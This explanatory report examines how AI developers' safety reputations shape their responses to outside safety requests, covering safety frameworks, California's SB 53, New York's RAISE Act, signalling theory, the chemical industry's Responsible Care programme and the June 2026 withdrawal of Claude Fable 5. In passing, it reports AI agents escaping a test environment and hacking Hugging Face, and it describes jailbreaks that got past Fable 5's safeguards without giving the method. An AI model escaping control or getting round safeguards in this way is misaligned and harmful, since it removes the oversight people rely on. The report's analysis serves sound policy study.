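# AI developers' safety reputations and how they respond to outside safety requests

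## What AI companies promise on safety, and who asks them for more

Companies that build advanced AI models often describe the technology as dangerous and themselves as careful with it. Outsiders then ask them to be more careful than they had planned, and the companies' responses can conflict with this image. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases.

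Safety branding is how a company publicly presents itself as careful about the dangers of its AI, in statements, policies and marketing. An external safety request is a request or demand from outside the company, made in the name of safety, to fix, delay, withdraw, disclose, give access to or stop something. A revealed priority is what a company's choices show it values more when two of its aims conflict, such as launching on schedule and testing for another month. The idea resembles revealed preference in economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they choose.

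The dangers range from chatbots that harm vulnerable users to models that carry out cyberattacks unsupervised, escape their developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Besides Anthropic, the companies that come up most are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta.

### From marketing to law

A company's safety promises differ most in what happens when it breaks them. The consequences are weakest for promises made in launch posts, in interviews and on websites. The company writes these itself, nobody checks them in advance, and breaking one usually leads to embarrassment but no financial loss.

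General consumer law can change that, and California is now testing how far. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and little human direction, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations and, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The total penalty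 would depend on how a court counts violations.

Safety frameworks are more exact. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The level of ability or risk at which the rules call for stronger protection or a halt is a threshold. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group The Midas Project, names four that vary in rigour but share this structure:

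- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then rules: if a model reaches a given ability, Anthropic adds a given safeguard or pauses. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by area of danger. A rating of "High" in cybersecurity, for example, calls for extra safeguards.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".
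- xAI's Risk Management Framework contains a plain number. A model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, may not go into use.

The xAI rule is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, since anyone with access to the model and the test can repeat the measurement. Google's depends on what someone at Google regards as "meaningful". In each case the company writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the result, and a framework alone carries no penalty for breaking it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade the developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *AI Safety Index* recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

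There was a decent case for starting this way. Gallagher, a critic of the arrangement, grants that the companies understood their systems best and that ordinary regulation could not keep pace. But the company that gains from a release also decides whether the model is safe enough to release, which is a conflict of interest.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes their terms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024. The signatories promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to guard their model weights (the numbers that make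 up a trained model), and to reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-made content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

Much of the wording is vague. In one passage, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it would be hard to say what would breach that. To score the companies, Wang and colleagues had to turn the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The scope was also narrow. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The pledges carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or inform the public. The pledges outlasted the Biden administration's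 executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US developers made a more specific promise. They told governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks that tie specific protections to tiered thresholds. This made company policy a commitment to governments, though still a voluntary one.

California then made that undertaking legally enforceable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A model below that line falls outside the act however capable it is, and from 2027 a state department must advise every year on whether the definition is still appropriate. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework and comply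 with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

SB 53 also applies to marketing. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The larger developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

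The definitions are narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which requires death, bodily injury, harm on that catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. So if an escaped model carries out a hack that injures nobody and does modest damage, the developer must report it only if the hack involved that kind of deception.

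New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, copies much of this, including the size limits and the list of what a framework must describe. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary of the final text, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), shows where the two differ.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | since 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 |
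| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from knowing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write further rules |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
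| Who can seek that penalty | the attorney general only | the attorney general; no private lawsuits |

In both states, companies write their own frameworks. Under SB 53, a company may loosen its rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the act sets up no inspections. The act also doesn't specify which document a company must submit. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner one for this purpose, which by Gallagher's account leaves its Responsible Scaling Policy legally unenforceable. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, who regards the lack of prescription as arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the right standard. That is a fair argument against putting detailed technical rules in a statute, but a weaker one against independent checks on whether a company followed the rules it chose. The fines are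 also small. A million dollars is about 26 minutes of sales at $20 billion a year, a rate Anthropic was reportedly nearing when Gallagher wrote.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Signing is optional, but the AI Act behind the code binds everyone who offers general-purpose AI models in the EU. The act's maximum fine for these providers is far higher, at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is greater. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2026.

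The American state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

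### Who asks, and for what

The people who make safety requests differ in what they know and in what they can do if a company refuses. Governments can legislate, investigate or take their contracts elsewhere. Official testers, chiefly the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, may get access to a model before the public does, but much of that access depends on the developer's cooperation. Independent researchers can publish what they find. A business partner, such as a cloud company that resells a model, has commercial leverage but also its own commercial interests. Campaigners rely mostly on publicity. A company's own staff know the most, and although they are insiders, a warning that an employee takes to the attorney general reaches the company from outside. SB 53 forbids retaliation against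 staff who handle these risks and have reasonable cause to make such a report.

Their requests vary at least as much in the burden they place on developers. Disclosure is usually the least burdensome. The Future of Life Institute sent nine developers a survey on their safety practices for its 2026 index, and five answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. Access is more burdensome, because it takes staff time and lets strangers look for embarrassing faults. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams spend thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

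A request to fix something often concerns a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, may need only a patch, but a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours, can call the entire defence into question. Agreeing to a delay gives competitors time, withdrawing a working product takes it away from people who already depend on it, and agreeing to stop may end a whole line of research. The developers have so far answered requests to stop with conditions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but, as the Future of Life Institute points out, only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

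A company can decline a safety request and bear the criticism, but it faces legal penalties if it defies a legal order. California moved from requests to orders when it served OpenAI with a subpoena for information on the Hugging Face affair, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The directive on Fable 5 was also an order. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic's compliance is therefore weak evidence of its priorities, since a company with no interest in safety would probably have complied too. Its public objection is better evidence because it was voluntary.

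### Reading a refusal

A company can refuse a safety request and still be sincere about safety. Sometimes the request is a poor one, as Anthropic argued of the June directive. It said that the reported jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party, but testers can check these claims. In other cases nobody can do what the request demands. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, a developer could meet a demand for perfect resistance only by not releasing a model. Safety aims can also conflict. A full account of a security hole helps attackers as well as reviewers, so SB 53 lets companies redact passages to protect cybersecurity or public safety.

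Refusing a demand can count in a company's favour. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This was not a safety request in the sense used here, because the Pentagon wanted looser limits. But Anthropic lost business by refusing, which is better evidence of its priorities than a written policy would be. The refusal does not show that Anthropic's military work is safe in general, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised that work in the same index.

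How strongly a refusal suggests that a developer is careless about safety depends on how much more often careless developers refuse than careful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer turns down 50% of the requests it gets and a careless one turns down 90%. One refusal then multiplies the odds that the developer is careless by only 1.8, while five multiply them by about 19. This calculation assumes that the five refusals are independent, which they may not be. If five groups ask for the same impossible thing, even a careful developer will refuse all five.

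## Why a safety reputation can make outside requests harder to accept

A company that warns about its own technology may win the trust of customers, regulators and recruits. Whether it deserves that trust depends partly on how easily a careless company could issue the same warnings. The economist Michael Spence described the same logic in the job market in 1973. Employers can't observe an applicant's ability directly, but they can see a degree. Even if the courses teach nothing useful, employers can infer ability from the degree as long as the higher wage makes studying worthwhile for able people but not for less able people, who find it harder.

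The same reasoning applies to safety measures. Let *b* be what a company gains when outsiders believe it is committed to safety. A measure separates committed companies from uncommitted ones only if

cost to a committed company < *b* < cost to an uncommitted company.

A costly signal is an action that is worth taking for a company committed to safety but not for an uncommitted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed to be committed is worth $20 million to either company. A safety framework costs about $1 million to write, so both publish one and outsiders learn almost nothing. Two months of outside testing before a launch might cost the committed company $15 million, because it had planned to fix most of the faults anyway, and the uncommitted one $40 million. Only the committed company would agree to that. A high cost is not enough by itself, because if the testing cost both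 companies $15 million, both would agree to it and outsiders would again learn almost nothing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) sorts signals by when the cost falls. Its models concern a state that may gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI and wants a rival state to believe it won't abuse it, since a frightened rival might attack first. Its four kinds of signal have rough equivalents among companies:

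- Tying hands: the signaller pays only if it later breaks its word. SB 53's fines do this to large developers, though only loosely.
- Sunk costs: the signaller pays at the start, whatever happens next, as when a company spends months on testing.
- Installment costs: the signaller keeps paying, for example for a permanent team that investigates misuse.
- Reducible costs: the signaller pays at the start but can recover part of the money later. A delayed launch is like this if some customers wait.

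### Policies on paper

Sociologists have a different explanation of why outsiders may learn little from a published policy. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules because the people they depend on expect them to, whether or not the rules help with the work. When following the rules would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps them as formal policy but works differently. This separation of formal policy from daily practice is called decoupling.

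This can happen without anyone lying. An AI company's policy staff could sincerely write a rule on pre-deployment testing while its product managers set a launch date that leaves testers three days. Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to avoid inspection and rely on everyone's good faith, because inspection would expose the gap between policy and practice. If that holds for AI, a company with a decoupled safety policy will readily hand over another document but resist giving outsiders access to its models and staff.

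The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further in 1989 with the idea of organised hypocrisy. An organisation often faces demands it cannot meet all at once, so it answers some with talk, others with decisions and others with action. An AI company might give campaigners a speech about caution and investors an early launch. On Brunsson's account, the speech makes the launch easier because it satisfies people who would otherwise object. Strong statements about safety could then be a sign of weaker practice, even though an outsider might take them as a sign of good practice.

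It is easy to accuse a company of hypocrisy, though. *Timely hypocrisy* observes that the word was once a religious and moral term and now refers to a much vaguer notion of inconsistency. Any large company has some gap between what it says and what it does, so the gap's size and duration are more informative than its existence.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has unusually good data on whether a voluntary safety programme changes conduct. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

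The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

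King and Lenox used the mandatory reports on toxic emissions that factories filed with the US government for 1987 to 1996. The sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, and 130 of those firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

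Firms with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. When King and Lenox pool all the firms, members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The gap is no longer statistically significant when they control for each firm's fixed characteristics, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. Members also lagged in a comparison with the years before the programme. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox also raise an innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier at the start.

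The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox credited mainly public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found worse results. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods meant to correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across all the plants fell by 4% a year.

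Over the same years, however, membership appears to have reduced accidents, by between 0.66 and 2.99 a year per 100 plants depending on the statistical method. This is perhaps because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By that logic, voluntary AI rules should work best against harms that hit the developer first, such as the theft of its model weights. The early evidence is discouraging. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments an average score of only 23% for securing their weights, though companies may have protections that they do not publicise.

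Responsible Care began requiring third-party certification in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results do not fit easily with King's later view, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The effect may depend on what the third party checks, since a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system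 without learning whether its emissions are falling.

Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited the competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish offenders. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

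The leading AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete hard. They also set their own targets and judge their own results, as the chemical companies did. Laws in California and the EU now supply some of the outside threat. Outsiders still have no equivalent of the emissions figures King and Lenox used, which every factory had to publish on the same terms. King and Lenox warn that without such figures, a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike.

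### How a reputation changes the answer to a request

A company's reputation for safety can make it more reluctant to agree when an outsider asks it to fix, delay or withdraw something, even if the company is sincere about safety.

One reason is that others judge a developer by its own warnings. If a company has said its models might help someone make a biological weapon, anyone who finds a fault in its safeguards can quote that warning back to it. A rival that has given no such warning has less to live up to. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that when a company's behaviour contradicts its statements about social responsibility, people perceive more hypocrisy if the statement came first. AI companies publish their safety frameworks in advance, so later behaviour that contradicts them is likely to seem more hypocritical.

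*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) argues that people resent hypocrites for sending a false signal, because condemning bad behaviour gains them credit for virtue that they have not earned. The Association for Psychological Science describes the paper's five online studies in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the first, 619 people read about misconduct such as cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. In the third, people rated hypocrites at about 32 on average, compared with 36 for those who lied outright about their conduct and 45 for wrongdoers who had said nothing. A replication with 338 people confirmed that liars are rated lower than silent wrongdoers, but the difference between liars and hypocrites could have been due to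 chance.

A company that sells its model partly on the strength of its safeguards also damages the product when it admits that somebody has found a universal jailbreak, and a plaintiff may quote the admission in court. Psychological research is more encouraging about some admissions. In the fourth study by Jordan and colleagues, "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour and admitted that they sometimes did it, were judged no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. But *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, which reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total, found that people who openly defend a flexible standard ("It is sometimes okay to lie") can be penalized more than hypocrites.

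These results are compatible if people forgive an admitted lapse, such as a jailbreak that a company reports, more easily than a relaxed standard. A company that drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is relaxing a standard and may get less credit for its candour than it hopes. However, the experiments on honesty were about individuals, and regulators or large customers may judge a company quite differently.

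Expertise can have a similar effect. A developer knows its model better than almost any outsider, and its staff have probably seen many false alarms, so they will often be right to doubt a new warning. But the same staff chose the safeguards, so an outsider who reports a serious flaw is also telling them they made a mistake. The more a company thinks of itself as the careful one, the more easily it can conclude that the outsider has misunderstood.

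Accepting an outside request can also set a precedent. If a company withdraws a model over a fault that every model shares, the next person to find such a fault can demand the same. The more similar requests a company expects, the more harm the precedent can do, and a company known for listening may expect many. It can limit the harm by explaining exactly what persuaded it, since later requesters would then have to match that evidence.

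Finally, a delay benefits rivals. Customers who need a model this month will buy someone else's, and some won't come back. A safety-minded company may also object that a delay would help less careful developers take the lead. That can be true, but it is also convenient to believe, because it lets the company present a commercial loss as a safety concern and would justify refusing almost any costly request.

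A safety reputation also gives a developer a reason to accept outside requests, because it makes refusing more damaging. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019), which combines two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms, found that consumers buy less from firms that falsely claim to be responsible. The best-regarded companies may have the most to lose. In an experiment with 450 people, nearly all of them British, participants read a company's glowing account of its social record, and some then read a magazine report that contradicted it. The contradiction did more harm to Clorox, which had an excellent reputation, than to Monsanto, which had a very poor one and started from a lower rating. Theorists had expected the opposite, that a good reputation would protect a company.

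### When agreeing is worth it to the company

These pressures fit into one inequality. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits accepts a request if

*V* + *R* > *L* + *P* + *A*

Here *V* is the value the company places on averting the harm, and *R* is the damage to its reputation from refusing. The terms that weigh against agreeing are *L*, the lost revenue, including from customers who move to rivals; *P*, the harm to the company from setting a precedent; and *A*, the harm to it from admitting the flaw. A stronger reputation for safety raises *R*, but it also tends to raise *A* and perhaps *P*, so theory alone doesn't settle whether it makes a company more or less willing to agree.

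*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses game theory to model a developer and the firms that build products on its AI. It in effect sets *R* at zero for the developer, assuming that the developer suffers no direct reputational loss or liability from accidents because it doesn't fully control how those firms train and deploy its AI. The developer can still have a reason to invest in safety, because the firms bear the costs of accidents and will pay it for additional safety training. The assumption is harder to defend for a company that sells a chatbot to the public under its own name.

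In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks a company to delay a launch by a month to repair a flaw. Agreeing would cost the company $55 million: $30 million in lost revenue, $10 million from setting a precedent and $15 million from admitting the flaw. Refusing would cost it $25 million in damage to its reputation. The researcher estimates that the repair would lower the chance of a $2 billion disaster by two percentage points, which makes it worth $40 million to society.

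Of three companies, the first accepts the estimate and counts the whole $40 million. The second cares just as much but trusts its own experts, who put the reduction at one point, or $20 million. The third agrees with those experts but gives harm to other people only half its weight, which leaves $10 million. The table shows each company's answer and compares *V* + *R* with *L* + *P* + *A* in millions of dollars.

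| Company | As described | If refusing costs $50 million | If admitting the flaw costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, accepts the researcher's estimate | accepts (65 against 55) | accepts (90 against 55) | accepts (65 against 40) |
| Committed, trusts its own estimate | refuses (45 against 55) | accepts (70 against 55) | accepts (45 against 40) |
| Less committed | refuses (35 against 55) | accepts (60 against 55) | refuses (35 against 40) |

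In the first column, a sincere company and a less sincere one both refuse, and an outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell them apart. Stronger public pressure gets all three companies to repair the flaw, which is better for safety, but outsiders then can't infer the companies' priorities from their agreement. If admitting a flaw is made less damaging to a company, the sincere company and the less sincere one give different answers, at least with these numbers. Legal protection for companies that report flaws promptly might have that effect.

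### Reading conduct as evidence

An outsider can rarely fill in the terms of the inequality, but can extend the earlier calculation about refusals to any kind of conduct. The outsider multiplies the odds that a company is committed by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of committed companies that would act as it did divided by the share of other companies that would. The hypothetical percentages below illustrate the method, starting from a 50% chance that the company is committed, or odds of 1 to 1.

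| What the company does | Committed companies that would do it | Other companies that would do it | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Refuses a well-founded request | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 17% |
| Refuses a poorly founded request | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 46% |

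The framework barely changes the estimate because nearly every company publishes one, as Spence's reasoning predicts for a signal that is easy to send. The delay is strong evidence of commitment only if the company delayed for safety. Some launches slip because the product isn't ready, and if 30% of uncommitted companies would have delayed anyway, the chance that the company is committed falls from 80% to 57%.

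A company that accepts a costly delay and later refuses a well-founded request ends up at 44%, if the two events are independent given its type. One unjustified refusal can therefore outweigh one costly delay, although different starting percentages could reverse that.

What a refusal shows about a company's commitment to safety depends heavily on whether the request was well founded, which is often in dispute. An outsider who thinks the request equally likely to be sound or unsound should expect 35% of committed companies and 60% of others to refuse it. A refusal then lowers the estimated probability that the company is committed from 50% to 37%. Checking the request would change that figure to 17% if it was sound or 46% if it was unsound, without any new information about the company.

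## The demand to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government's case against Claude Fable 5 rested partly on Anthropic's own warnings. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay that called AI a "serious civilisational challenge" (Stan, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, 2026). In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) puts the first group at 12 US technology and financial firms, with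 about 40 more software companies to follow.

In early June, Amodei also argued that governments should have the power to block or reverse the release of such models if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. The White House's executive order of 2 June only asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before a wide release, and did not require it.

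### The launch on 9 June

A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

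Anthropic called these safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but disclosed their limits. Outside researchers in its bug bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, while UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites details Anthropic published with the model, which show that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 knowing that skilled testers could get past at least some of its safeguards. It expected serious attacks to be slow and costly enough for its monitoring to catch them before anyone used them widely.

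### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, tested Fable 5 in the days after the launch and found a way to get cybersecurity help that the classifiers should have blocked. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading developers' models.

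Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a different origin for the warning, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to a government request for feedback. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which doesn't name them.

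The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that the NSA concluded Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. A White House official told Politico that the administration felt it had "proof".

On Friday 12 June, senior officials met in the morning and then tried to reach Amodei. They first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to Anthropic. Over three calls, he spoke to about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less risky than a jailbreak that disabled all the safeguards. The officials urged him to take the model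 down and work with the government on a fix. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Lutnick's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, three days after its release.

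### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, in which Sacks attributes his account to conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is at least partly second-hand. Most of the other people who described the calls did so anonymously, including in Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*.

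| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the government had cleared the launch | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order (Axios) | The government explicitly approved it (Axios), or at least did not object (Axios) |
| Whether Anthropic had a choice | Officials begged it for hours to cooperate, and the order was a last resort (Politico) | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and never asked it to work with them (Politico) |
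| What evidence it received | The NSA had confirmed Amazon's findings (Politico) | The first call gave no details (Fox Business), and by evening there was only verbal evidence (Anthropic) |
| Whether it refused | Amodei said the jailbreak was not serious and refused to fix it (Sacks) | It never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) |

The accounts of the deadline can be reconciled. Anthropic's side says the 90-minute warning came at 1 pm, so it would have expired at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the directive arrived at 5:21 pm. Officials could have issued an ultimatum and then spent hours pressing Anthropic to comply. Until the directive arrived, Anthropic faced a demand, not a formal order. But the demand did carry a threat, since Axios reports that the administration had brought up export controls about two weeks earlier, after a foreign telecom company with alleged Chinese ties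 got access to Mythos.

Anthropic denies refusing to fix the flaw, but the officials also wanted the model taken offline. Nobody disputes that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until the directive arrived. It is therefore fair to say that the company declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it refused to fix the flaw. Sacks describes a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, but withdrawal may have been the only realistic option, because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes.

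Anthropic's complaint about evidence also needs some qualification. The letter gave no specifics, but by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. It could judge that report on its merits but could not know whether the government had other evidence, such as the NSA's analysis or whatever the other five companies had found.

Officials also gave reasons that a repair could not have addressed. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this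 in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the NSA was not neutral when the White House asked it to assess Amazon's findings. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes a possible conflict of interest in the Post's story, because Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

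### The argument for pausing first

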